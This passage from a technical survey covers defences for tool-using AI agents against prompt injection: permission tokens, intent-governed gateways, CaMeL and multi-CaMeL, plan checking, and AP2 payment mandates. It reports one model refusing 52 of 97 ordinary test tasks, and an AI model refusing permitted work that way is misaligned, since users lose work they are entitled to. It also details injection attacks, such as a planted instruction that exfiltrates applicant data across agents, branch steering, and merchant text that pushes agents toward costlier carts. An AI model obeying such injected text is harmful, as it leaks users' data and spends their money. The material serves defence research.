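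Permissions and intent records are equivalent when P equals M, meaning the agent has exactly the permissions the record describes. A payment token that works only for the approved $199 purchase comes close to this. Macaroons also combine the two, because the agent needs the token to make any request, and the service checks each request against the token's caveats, much as a verifier tests a mandate's constraints. The wallet permissions that some blockchain users grant for repeated spending combine them in a similar way.

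A plain capability for a file doesn't record how often it has been used, so a verifier still has to count the uses to enforce a limit of ten. A capability also shows only that somebody gave the agent access, whereas a signed mandate is evidence of what the user approved.

Omissions also affect mandates and capabilities differently. If nobody restricts the payees in an open mandate, the agent can pay anyone, whereas an agent that hasn't been given a capability for a file can't access it. Macaroons are closer to mandates in this respect, since a forgotten caveat leaves the token too broad.

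### Deriving permissions from a request

Somebody still has to decide which permissions a task needs. A company may let its agent read, export, create and delete records because different tasks require each of these. But when an employee writes "Show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies", the agent only needs to read. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a gateway between the agent and the company's data that works out the narrower set:

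1. The gateway takes the user's own message and leaves out attachments, web pages and tool results.
2. Fixed rules or a language model turn the message into a certificate. This is an intent record that lists the permitted types of action, the records and amounts they may involve, and an expiry time. A sample certificate lasts five minutes.
3. The gateway hides every tool that the certificate doesn't cover. For the request above, the export tool disappears.
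4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway compares the type of action, the records and the amounts with the certificate. If they don't match, it refuses or asks for clarification. If they match, it carries out the call or, when the risk is higher, sends it for review, for example as a draft.

The certificate can only remove permissions that the company has granted. A mistake in step 2 therefore can't give the agent new permissions, but it can leave the agent with more than the user asked for. The design doesn't require the user to read or sign the certificate, so the user may never notice such a mistake.

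Step 4 catches misuse of a tool the agent legitimately needs, such as creating an entry for 2,350 when the user asked for one for 23.50. When a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the gateway first issues a certificate for reading. It issues one for deleting only after the user has chosen a record.

Zhu and Wang tested the parts separately on 12 simulated tasks, seven of which were attacks or ambiguous requests. They wrote the certificates themselves.

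| Protection | Unsafe actions carried out, of 7 | Unneeded high-risk tools visible, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions to the model | 7 | 33 |
| Company-wide permissions, with drafts for risky changes | 1 | 33 |
| Hiding tools | 2 | 0 |
| Checking calls | 0 | 33 |
| Hiding tools and checking calls | 0 | 0 |

Real models gave similar results. The researchers ran 54 attacks on each of three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-Next-80B. With all the tools visible, the models proposed something unsafe in 50%, 89% and 93% of cases. Hiding the unneeded tools reduced this to 44%, 59% and 70%, and checking the calls stopped all the remaining unsafe proposals.

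Writing a good certificate proved harder than enforcing one. On 55 requests, the three models identified the correct type of action 73% to 85% of the time, but correctly limited which records it could involve only 18% to 58% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B set these limits most accurately, but it marked 86% of high-risk requests for immediate execution, and the gateway then has to override those decisions.

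In the full test, the models both wrote the certificates and proposed the calls:

| | Attacks and ambiguous requests | Ordinary tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 198 | 108 |
| Carried out | 0 unsafe actions | 0 tasks completed |
| Saved as drafts for review | 40 unsafe drafts | 36 useful drafts |

The absence of unsafe actions means little, because the system didn't complete any ordinary tasks either. A gateway that refused everything would have had the same results. In 67 of the 108 ordinary trials, the model's call was malformed. Today's best models are much more capable than the ones tested and would probably make fewer such errors. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the same models without certificates, so the test doesn't establish how much the certificates contributed.

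In 24 of the 40 unsafe drafts, the call inflated an amount, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. None of these drafts took effect, but a tired reviewer might approve one.

Zhu and Wang then rescored the same results under stricter rules for the limits. Unsafe drafts fell from 40 to zero, but useful drafts also fell, from 36 to 15. Zhu and Wang wrote these rules after seeing the failures, so new attacks might well get through.

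*ToolFence* (2026) describes a similar system, in which an isolated model receives only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions. If the request states the recipient and amount of a money transfer, the model can fix both exactly, which is a strong protection. But if the user writes "pay the attached invoice", those details are in a document the model never receives.

### Taking a permission back

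A long-standing objection to capabilities is that nobody can revoke them. The owner of a file can delete a name from an access list, but can't remove a token from another program.

Miller and colleagues accept this, but show how to revoke the access without revoking the capability. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are programs, and Alice wants to give Bob temporary access to Carol. Alice creates a forwarder, which passes messages on to Carol, and gives Bob a capability for the forwarder only. When Alice switches the forwarder off, Bob still has the capability, but the forwarder no longer passes on his messages. If Bob has shared the capability with a fourth program, Ted, Ted loses access as well. A user could give an agent access to a mailbox in the same way, and if the user later cancelled that access, the agent's next request would fail.

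Birgisson and colleagues list four options for tokens: very short lifetimes, caveats that require fresh proof, a central list of cancelled tokens, and splitting a permission into parts that the holder must collect each time. Short lifetimes are the simplest. A token that expires within a minute hardly needs cancelling, but the user's software must keep renewing it during a long task. These techniques answer the objection well, but none of them can retrieve what the agent has already read or sent.

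### Who writes the permissions

Writing fine-grained permissions is a lot of work, and developers are tempted to give an agent all its tools and passwords at the start, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes. The paper lists five things to limit: the tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the details of each call, the data that comes back, and the authority that other agents inherit. Hardly anyone will specify all this by hand for every task.

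Some permissions don't have to be set separately, because users often grant them by expressing what they want. In Miller's "cat" example, the user gives the program access to two files by naming them. Similarly, a user who attaches a spreadsheet to a request both chooses the file and grants access to it. This works for anything the user can point to.

Software can also learn which permissions a type of task needs. The system in *PRISM* (2026) takes tools away from an agent, checks whether it can still complete its task, and builds a small set of roles from the results. A separate program then assigns each new task to a role, based only on the task's description. The roles gave agents 78.3% less authority than full access, and the agents completed 78.2% of their tasks. The "blast radius", a measure of the damage a compromised agent could do, fell from 100% to 15.9%.

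That would save a lot of work, but a learned role reflects what similar tasks needed rather than what this user approved, and a task that needs something unusual may fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Zhu and Wang's results show why, since their system looks perfect when judged only by the attacks it prevents.

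Neither approach fully covers tasks where the permissions needed are unknown when the task starts. Miller notes that the least authority a program needs changes as it runs, so a list fixed at launch will be too long for some steps or too short for others.

### Shells and browsers

Some tools give an agent broad powers even when its token lists few permissions. An agent whose only permission is to use a shell can still run almost any command, and an agent with a browser can do whatever the user's logged-in accounts allow.

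Miller distinguishes permission, a direct right to use something, from authority, which includes every effect a program can cause through other programs. If Bob has no permission to write to a computer's password file, but Alice does and writes whatever Bob asks, Bob has authority over the file. Similarly, a shell can carry out an agent's requests using permissions the agent doesn't hold directly, so a count of the agent's permissions can badly understate what it can do.

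The usual reply is to restrict the tool as well as the agent. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) requires tools themselves to use only parts of the system that respect capabilities. If a shell runs in an isolated environment with access to one folder and no network connection, even the most destructive command can damage only that folder.

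Browsers are harder to restrict. The user's software can start one with no saved logins and limit it to a single shop's website. But once the agent logs in there, the shop typically treats it as the user, so the agent can change the delivery address or close the account as easily as it can buy sneakers. Only the shop can offer a login with fewer permissions.

Zhu and Wang's gateway refuses a call, or asks for clarification, when it can't put a limit on what the call will do. That is safe, but it would rule out many ordinary shell commands. A programming agent needs the shell constantly, so it is more practical to give it an isolated copy of the project and let the user decide which changes to keep.

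## Fixing the whole plan before the agent reads anything

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but within them the agent still chooses its next action, often just after reading text from a stranger. A fixed plan removes that choice because a model decides the whole sequence of steps before the agent reads any outside content, and ordinary software then carries the steps out. Here the plan is the intent record, and it specifies both the actions and their order.

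### The argument

The case for a fixed plan has three premises:

1. Injected text can change an agent's steps only if the model that chooses the steps reads the text first.
2. Under a fixed plan, the model chooses every step before the agent reads any outside content.
3. The software that carries out the plan never adds a step.

Injected text therefore cannot change the steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The plan is to read today's calendar and then email john.doe@company.com. Suppose a stranger has sent the user a calendar invitation with an instruction in its description to forward the user's inbox. The plan has no forwarding step, so the assistant does not forward the inbox.

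The argument holds however easily malicious text can mislead the model, which sets fixed plans apart from defences that train a model to resist such text or try to filter it out. Other researchers tailored attacks to twelve defences of those kinds and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*.

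The second premise fails if the request itself contains outside content. A user who pastes in an e-mail and types "deal with this" has shown the model a stranger's text before the model has chosen any actions.

Even when all three premises hold, fixing the plan protects only its steps. The e-mail to John Doe consists of text from the calendar, so text in the invitation can still change what he reads. In a plan to pay a bill, injected text might change the account number.

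Plans with conditions give an attacker more opportunities. If the plan is to book a second hotel when the first is full, a false notice that the first is full will trigger the second booking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe an extreme case from their tests in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. A user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the model wrote a plan that could carry out whichever tool call the file requested. The plan therefore allowed the attacker's action, and the attack succeeded.

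Garby and colleagues also worked out how much a fixed plan achieves by itself. AgentDojo's banking tests pair 16 tasks with nine attacks, for 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool or file that the user's task never involves, such as a money transfer when the user only wants a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan may already contain the steps the attacker needs, so the attack could succeed just by changing the data.

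### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), fixes the plan and also tracks the data. It builds on the proposal in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) to divide an assistant between two language models. The model that takes the user's request and can use tools never receives outside content, which is read by a second model that has no tools.

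In Willison's design, ordinary software passes material between the two models under placeholder names. If the user wants a summary of the latest e-mail, the first model requests the e-mail and receives only the name $VAR1. It then requests a summary of $VAR1 from the second model, receives only the name $VAR2, and instructs the software to display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the e-mail may distort the summary, but it never reaches the first model, which has the tools.

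CaMeL has three parts:

- The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a complete program for the task in a restricted version of Python.
- The quarantined model reads outside content when the program tells it to. It has no tools, and it has to answer in a form that the program specifies, such as an e-mail address.
- The interpreter is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools. It labels each value with its sources and its permitted readers, and a value that depends on other values inherits their labels.

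Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one policy that denies a change to the user's password unless the new password came from a trusted source.

CaMeL's planning model never sees what the tools return, so it has to write code to handle their output in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can read the output and adapt. While preparing their tests for *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that developers have to add an exact description of each tool's output.

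In the earlier notation, R now consists of the program and the policies. The program comes from this one request and governs the steps. The policies are standing rules that somebody wrote beforehand, and they govern the data. The design doesn't require the user to read the program before it runs, so the user approves it only in the sense of having made the request.

### One request, step by step

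The CaMeL paper's main example, which Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reproduces, is a user who asks, "Can you send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting?" The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The program has five steps:

| Step | What the labels show about the result |
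| --- | --- |
| 1. Find the latest meeting notes | They come from a file that other people may have edited |
| 2. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name | It depends on the notes |
| 3. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | It depends on the notes |
| 4. Fetch the document with that name | It depends on the name, and only certain people may read it |
| 5. Send the document to the address | The policy decides whether this call may go ahead |

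Suppose an attacker has edited the notes and replaced Bob's address with their own. The quarantined model extracts the attacker's address, and all five steps stay the same. A system with only a fixed plan would send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL's interpreter applies its policy first. In Willison's simplified version, the system may send an e-mail without asking only if the user's policies already trust the recipient. Otherwise it can ask the user to approve the message. A policy can also refuse to send private data to somebody who isn't among its permitted readers. With both rules in force, the outcome depends on what the notes contain:

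| Contents of the notes | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Bob's usual address, and a document he may read | CaMeL sends it |
| A new address for Bob that the policies don't list | CaMeL asks the user |
| The attacker's address | CaMeL asks the user, or refuses because the attacker isn't a permitted reader |
| Bob's usual address, but the name of a salary file he may not read | CaMeL refuses |
| Bob's usual address, but the name of a different document he may read | CaMeL sends the wrong document |
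| An added instruction to forward the user's inbox | Nothing happens, because no step forwards anything |

The wrong document gets through because the labels record where its name came from and who may read it, but not what Bob asked for. This does little harm to secrecy, since Bob could have opened the document anyway.

The weak point is that the user has to judge whether an unfamiliar address is genuine. Bob's new address and the attacker's address produce the same approval prompt. Approval fatigue, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's problems, makes mistakes more likely. The user can avoid the prompt by typing Bob's address into the original request, because CaMeL treats values from the user as trusted.

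### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo in 2025 with o3, then a leading OpenAI model. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and none of the attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and companies charge for.

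*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the result slightly differently, as eliminating "nearly all" attacks. Garby and colleagues explain the two attacks that counted as successes. In one, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a document specified, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's automatic scoring wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack. Neither shows a failure of the mechanism, though the first would still cost a real user money.

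Later tests suggest that the policies are expensive. The table shows how many of AgentDojo's banking tasks CaMeL completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Test | Model | Without policies | With policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garby and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | 37.5% |

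Three quite different models each completed the equivalent of six tasks out of 16, so the limit probably comes from the policies rather than the models' ability. Across all 97 AgentDojo tasks, again with no attacks, the figures from Nikolaou and colleagues imply that CaMeL completed 49 and blocked 26. The other 22 failed because the program didn't do what the user wanted. An automated test has no user to ask, but a deployed system could complete many of the blocked tasks by sending its user more approval requests.

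In Garby and colleagues' reruns, five of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none of 588 with them. On those numbers, a user gives up nearly half the completed tasks to prevent less than 1% of the attacks. But AgentDojo's attacks are a fixed set that recent models often ignore, and the policies could be far more valuable against an attacker who had studied CaMeL. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar defences, point out that nobody has yet systematically tested such systems against attackers who adapt to them.

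Such an attacker could not change the planned steps, so they would look for mistakes in the labels instead. Garby and colleagues found one in CaMeL's interpreter, which treats text as trusted even after a program has inserted an untrusted value into it.

They also built Randori, an agent whose interpreter comes with a machine-checked proof that it tracks data correctly. Randori first rehearses its program on artificial data. The program may "endorse" a particular untrusted value, which means accepting it for a sensitive action, but the planning model has to decide this before the agent reads any real data. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks using GPT-5.2, twice CaMeL's rate with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced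 the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori blocked every attack on the two models the researchers retested, but its task completion rate fell by 10 to 13 percentage points.

Endorsement seems a sensible compromise because it confines the user's exposure to the values that the plan singles out in advance. But the planning model chooses those values on the user's behalf, and nothing prevents it from endorsing too many.

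AgentDojo also suits fixed plans unusually well. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in their own test require this, and CaMeL completed none of them.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call against its policies just before the call runs. If a plan is bound to break a rule at its last step, the agent carries out the earlier steps first and may leave the job half done. Checking calls one at a time also makes it hard to detect that a plan leaves something out.

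CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, examines the whole program before any of it runs. They illustrate it with an agent that helps a company's security team respond to alerts. One of the team's rules is that the agent must resolve every incident ticket it opens or pass it to specialists. They write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time:

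always (ticket opened ⇒ eventually (ticket resolved or passed on))

The check has four stages:

1. Software turns the program into a map of states, with one state for each point in the program and arrows to whatever can happen next. A condition becomes a fork, and a loop becomes an arrow back and an arrow out.
2. It labels each state with the tool the program calls there, the tools it has already called, and whether any argument depends on untrusted content.
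3. A model checker, which is a program that examines every route through the map, tests each rule.
4. If some route breaks a rule, the software describes that route to the planning model, which rewrites the program. The check then starts again, up to a set number of attempts.

The map leaves out what the conditions test, so the checker also checks routes that could never occur. CaMeLoT therefore sometimes rejects a safe plan.

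CaMeLoT also has to judge values that don't exist yet. In one example, a program reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in the messages, and writes to that address. A rule requires a trusted recipient, so CaMeLoT rejects the plan without running anything. It would do so even if the channel contained Bob's real address, because nobody can know that beforehand. CaMeL's policies therefore still have to run later. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The planning model wrote a workable program for 75 tasks, and the two systems reached the same decision on 59 of them.

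The researchers then wrote seven rules for the security team and an unsafe plan to break each one. Four of the rules were:

| Rule | Unsafe plan |
| --- | --- |
| Confirm which computer is affected before disconnecting it | Disconnects it first |
| Get human approval before any drastic action | Disconnects the computer without approval |
| Resolve every ticket or pass it on | Opens a ticket and leaves it |
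| Disconnect the affected computer at some point | Never disconnects it |

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This is weak evidence that CaMeLoT is the better defence, because the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't easily express. The result does show that a check on a whole plan can enforce kinds of rules that a check on single calls misses.

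In a follow-up, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the plans, and CaMeLoT caught all four bad ones. One request came from an analyst who was short of time and told the agent to skip the approval. This request involved no attacker, so the rules acted as a second record, in which the company limited what its own employee could authorize.

Mandates and permissions can only forbid things, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them. CaMeLoT can also require the plan to contain an action, as the last rule in the table does, but it can't guarantee that the action will work when the agent takes it.

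Such requirements can come from the user's request. A language model selects them from a short list of forms, such as "B only after A", and ordinary code translates them into logic. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if any look suspicious. The resulting rule requires that a password change remain possible after the check.

The model identified exactly the right set of required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks. Its mistakes in the other 12 could lead CaMeLoT to reject a good plan or accept an incomplete one. Having ordinary code write the formulas was worthwhile, because when the researchers let four models write the logic directly, the best produced fully valid formulas for 96 tasks but the weakest did so for only 12.

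### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the group when agents hand tasks to one another.

They built a group with a coordinator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send e-mail and Slack messages. CaMeL protected all three, without any policies. The user's request was "Send a summary of all job applicant info to Julie on Slack." In the database, the researchers planted an instruction to send the data to ruth@email.com as well. The attack then unfolded as follows:

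1. The coordinator's program asked the database agent for the applicants' records. Neither agent's planning model saw them.
2. The coordinator's quarantined model summarized the records, and the planted instruction survived in the summary.
3. The coordinator's program put the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
4. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step, which e-mailed the applicants' details to Ruth.

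The second premise of the fixed-plan argument was true of the first two agents but not of the notification agent, whose planning model read outside content before choosing its steps. Willison had warned in 2023 against passing a quarantined model's output along a chain to a model with tools.

The repair, called multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two separate inputs. One is an instruction, which the planning model reads. The other is a set of named values, which the agent's program can use but the planning model can't see. The coordinator might now send the instruction "send the provided content to the recipient", with "Julie" and the summary as values. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The values keep their labels when they move between agents, so policies can still apply to them.

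Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each arrangement. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL on each agent relied on data that became an instruction as it passed to another agent.

The protection cost some models much more than others:

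| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

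Fable 5's figures look low because it refused 52 of the 97 tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the test with attacks. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version. Stronger models generally lose less performance with CaMeL, presumably because they better anticipate what a program will need. Most of the remaining failures happened when an agent discovered partway through that it needed a step the program didn't contain.

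Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the further drop in completed tasks under multi-CaMeL as modest. That is fair for Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 completed about a third fewer tasks than it did with CaMeL on each agent. In this test, multi-CaMeL prevented very few additional attacks. However, AgentDojo's attacks predate the weakness that multi-CaMeL addresses, and an attacker who knew that a company used several agents could deliberately target that weakness. Multi-CaMeL also works only when every agent takes instructions from a single parent, so it doesn't yet cover agents that talk to one another freely or share a memory.

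### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on correct labels and policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. If a developer marks a shared folder as trusted, the interpreter will accept a file that an attacker puts there. An attacker may also be able to infer secrets indirectly, for example from whether a policy stopped a program.

CaMeL controls what an agent does, and its designers explicitly exclude from its scope text that misleads the person reading it. Willison's early proposal had the same gap. In one of his examples, an attacker injects instructions for the assistant to scramble the user's private data and tell the user to paste the result into a website to get a picture of a monkey. If the user does so, the data leaks even though the agent has only displayed text.

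A summary that repeats false information can do more damage, because it can shape the user's next request. Suppose an attacker poses as a supplier and e-mails a new bank account number, and the agent summarizes the e-mail accurately. The user then types, "Pay the supplier's invoice to the new account," and includes the number. The planning model writes a correct program, and the interpreter labels the account number as coming from the user, so the policy allows the payment.

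## When a valid record does not match what the user wanted

The payment to the false supplier passes every check, but the user didn't want to pay a thief. Intent records make such failures easy to overlook, because they invite the following argument:

1. The user approved this record.
2. The record states what the user wanted.
3. The action fits the record.
4. So the user wanted the action.

### The premise that nothing checks

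A signature supports the first premise fairly strongly if the user's own device signed after a fingerprint check, and less strongly if the company that supplies the agent signed for the user. The verifier establishes the third premise by computing C(R, a, h), and anyone with the same documents can repeat the calculation. Neither the signature nor the calculation is evidence for the second premise, because a badly drafted record can be signed and matched just as well as a good one.

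The second premise is stronger than the argument needs. Let M be the set of actions the record allows, as before, and let W be the set of actions the user would be happy with. A record can leave out much of what the user wanted and still be safe as long as M lies entirely inside W, because the user would then be happy with any action the verifier accepts.

A record can be too narrow or too broad, and only the first error is easy to notice. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $200 for the gold sneakers, but the record sets the limit at $150. The record then excludes something in W, so the verifier rejects the $199 pair and the buyer sees an error message. If the record instead allows any shoes up to $200, M extends beyond W. The agent may buy the wrong pair, and the buyer won't notice until the parcel arrives.

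An exact cart makes the premise much easier to satisfy because M contains only one purchase for the buyer to judge. An open mandate may allow thousands of purchases, and the buyer has to imagine the worst of them.

W can also change after the user signs. Someone might give the buyer the same sneakers that afternoon, but the mandate remains valid until it expires or the buyer cancels it. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let users manage their active mandates and notify users even when the agents act on their own. This helps only if the user remembers that the mandate exists.

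A valid record can fail to match what the user wanted because the user made a mistake, the agent misread the request, or someone else's text influenced the draft. The signed record looks the same in all three cases.

### What AP2 relies on

AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker, so it doesn't depend on agents to resist prompt injection. If injected text leads an agent to choose a bad product, AP2 relies on the merchant's signature to show that the offer is genuine and on the constraints to limit the damage.

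The merchant's signature doesn't help when the merchant wrote the misleading text. The value of the constraints depends on who drafts them. The shopping agent does this, even though it is a potential attacker that the constraints are supposed to contain. The specification treats as out of scope how the agent works out what the user wants.

AP2 says in its security section that constraints bound the worst case. Elsewhere it says that they let a verifier confirm that a purchase matches "the User's intent", which assumes the second premise. The first claim is the one to rely on, because a buyer who reads only "at most $200" can still lose no more than $200 on each purchase, however badly the agent drafted the rest.

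Even this bound exists only if the record contains limits, and the list of constraints is optional. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined the two sample shopping agents that come with version 0.2. The agent for absent buyers fills in a list of allowed payees and an amount range, but the agent for buyers who are present creates both mandates with no constraints. Tests in AP2's software kit confirm that an empty list produces no violations.

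This is less alarming than it sounds, because a buyer who is present approves an exact cart, which is stricter than any set of limits. But if the agent has been misled, the buyer's reading of the cart is the only check before payment. Developers also tend to copy sample code, and one who adapted this agent for absent buyers but forgot to add constraints could give it signed permission to buy anything from anyone.

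### The context before the signature

Aviv and colleagues set out to find such gaps systematically in their August 2026 analysis of version 0.2. They divided a purchase into five phases, from setting up keys to storing the records afterwards. They also described five ways of deploying AP2, such as one agent on each side or a marketplace that fronts for other sellers. They then worked out who might attack, through which part of the system, with what access and for what purpose. The result was a catalogue of 48 threats, each of which they scored with this formula:

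score = 0.97 × (V + A) / 2

V is a standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, from 0 to 10. A is the sum of ten features that can make an attack on an agent worse, such as autonomy and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The factor of 0.97 reflects that the attacks exist only as demonstrations. When outside text distorts what an agent writes into a mandate, V is 8.3 and A is 6.5, which gives a score of 7.2. This is one of the eight threats that reach the high band, which starts at 7.0, in at least one deployment.

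One person assigned all these scores, so the researchers asked eight other experts to rate a sample of 25 threats. Their ratings matched the original severity band 111 times out of 120. This agreement shows that the scoring rules are clear, but not how often such attacks will happen. To test whether the catalogue was complete, the researchers also ran a general threat-modelling tool on the same deployments. It found 32 of the 48 threats, at least in part, and none that the catalogue lacked.

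Aviv and colleagues' main finding is that AP2 protects a mandate only once it is signed. Before then, the agent decides what to write in the mandate based on catalogue entries, tool results and messages from other agents, none of which the signature covers. An attacker who can influence this material can change what the mandate says without forging anything. In their security requirements, the researchers therefore ask verifiers to keep the agent within the approved limits, but explicitly don't assume that those limits express what the user meant.

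Ten of the 48 threats result in a mandate that means something the user didn't intend, and some need no misleading text. If a request doesn't mention a seller, for instance, the agent may leave the payee open instead of asking. Automated tools catch only some of these problems. The researchers built a scanner for AP2 systems and planted cases of distorted context in three types of deployment, and the scanner found the problem in two.

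They recommend that an agent's software take prices from a merchant's text but never raise a limit or drop a restriction because of it. The trusted surface should also refuse a maximum above the user's limit. That check would have prevented the mismatch in their camera example, in which the user asked to spend $50 but approved $80.

The trusted surface can enforce the user's price limit only if it gets the limit from somewhere other than the agent's draft. The simplest way would be for the user to type "$50" on the trusted surface. This would take a few seconds, and no language model would be involved in setting the limit. It wouldn't work as well for specifying the goods, because few people know the stock code of the camera they want.

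### Checking the cart against the listing

In a September 2026 study, Louck and colleagues measured how often merchant-controlled text leads an agent to a valid but unwanted cart. They tested AP2's sample agent for buyers who are present, using both its default Google model and that model's successor. In 56% of 50 tests, the signed cart differed from what the shop had listed. In 73% of 90 tests, the agent recommended a more expensive product when a cheaper one would have met the request. The researchers had refined their texts against undefended agents, so these rates are probably higher than an ordinary merchant would achieve.

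Models differed widely. The agent chose the costlier product 23% to 73% of the time across 17 Google models, 41% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 1% with Claude Opus 5. Training can evidently make a model resist, but the maintainers of a payment protocol can't control which model a buyer's agent runs on.

Their proposed defence, A-VIP, therefore relies mainly on comparing documents instead of judging what the merchant's text means. It ties down two things:

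- The first is access to payment details. In the tests, a misled agent often looked up another customer's details. It did so before any cart existed, so no mandate could have prevented it. Under A-VIP the agent can't name a customer. It presents its session number, and the wallet identifies the customer from the login and returns a token that works once, for one merchant and one cart.
- The second is the cart. When the shop displays its products, the agent's software records each one's identifier, price and currency. A-VIP later accepts the signed cart only if every line matches a recorded product and price, the quantity is no more than the user asked for, the currency is the same, and the lines add up to the total. The payee must also be the merchant that displayed the product.

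A-VIP blocked all seven kinds of altered cart that the researchers tried, and its comparisons with the intent record raised no false alarms. These comparisons need no threshold, because a price either equals the recorded price or doesn't. A-VIP also includes a scanner for suspicious wording, which wrongly flagged 12% of harmless cases in a stress test. The researchers treat the scanner only as a secondary signal.

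Real shops may list charges less clearly than the tests do. A-VIP accepts tax and delivery as separate lines if the shop displayed them or the user authorized them, but some shops mention a delivery charge only at the last step, and the check would refuse those orders. The design also assumes that the shopping agent records the listing honestly, whereas AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. To be safe under AP2's assumptions, ordinary code that the language model can't influence would have to record the listing.

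AP2's own constraints also performed well once somebody had filled them in. Louck and colleagues collected unwanted results from tests on 27 models and worked out which rule would have caught each kind:

| Unwanted result | Cases | Rule that catches all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The money goes to a different seller | 634 | A list of allowed payees |
| The price is higher than the shop displayed | 534 | A cap at the displayed price |
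| The cart contains an extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | Comparison with the listing |
| The agent picks a costlier product, honestly listed | 567 | A tight cap |

An absent buyer's mandate with a payee list and a tight cap would thus have stopped everything except the extra items.

### Why some choices have to go back to the user

Comparing the cart with the listing does not catch the more expensive product, because the shop sells it at the displayed price and the cart's lines add up. In a test on 68 carts that resulted from this kind of steering, A-VIP's comparisons accepted all 68.

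Comparing the action with the record more carefully wouldn't help. Suppose two buyers ask for running shoes in the same words. The first would like the $180 pair because it lasts longer, and the agent picks it. The second would be content with the $120 pair, but a misled agent picks the $180 pair. The two carts are identical, and so are the two records. A verifier computes C from the record, the action and the history, so it must return the same result for both purchases and can't block the second without also blocking the first.

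The two buyers differ in what they prefer, so somebody has to ask them. A-VIP compares the cart with the cheapest product in the catalogue that meets the request. If the cart costs more and the user hasn't set a spending limit, the agent has to ask for confirmation. This rule flagged all 68 carts.

The rule also interrupts buyers who do want the better product. In a test of 24 legitimate requests for which the more expensive product was correct, the rule triggered a confirmation request for all 16 without a budget and none of the eight with one. The researchers conclude that stating a budget removes the unnecessary questions while keeping the protection.

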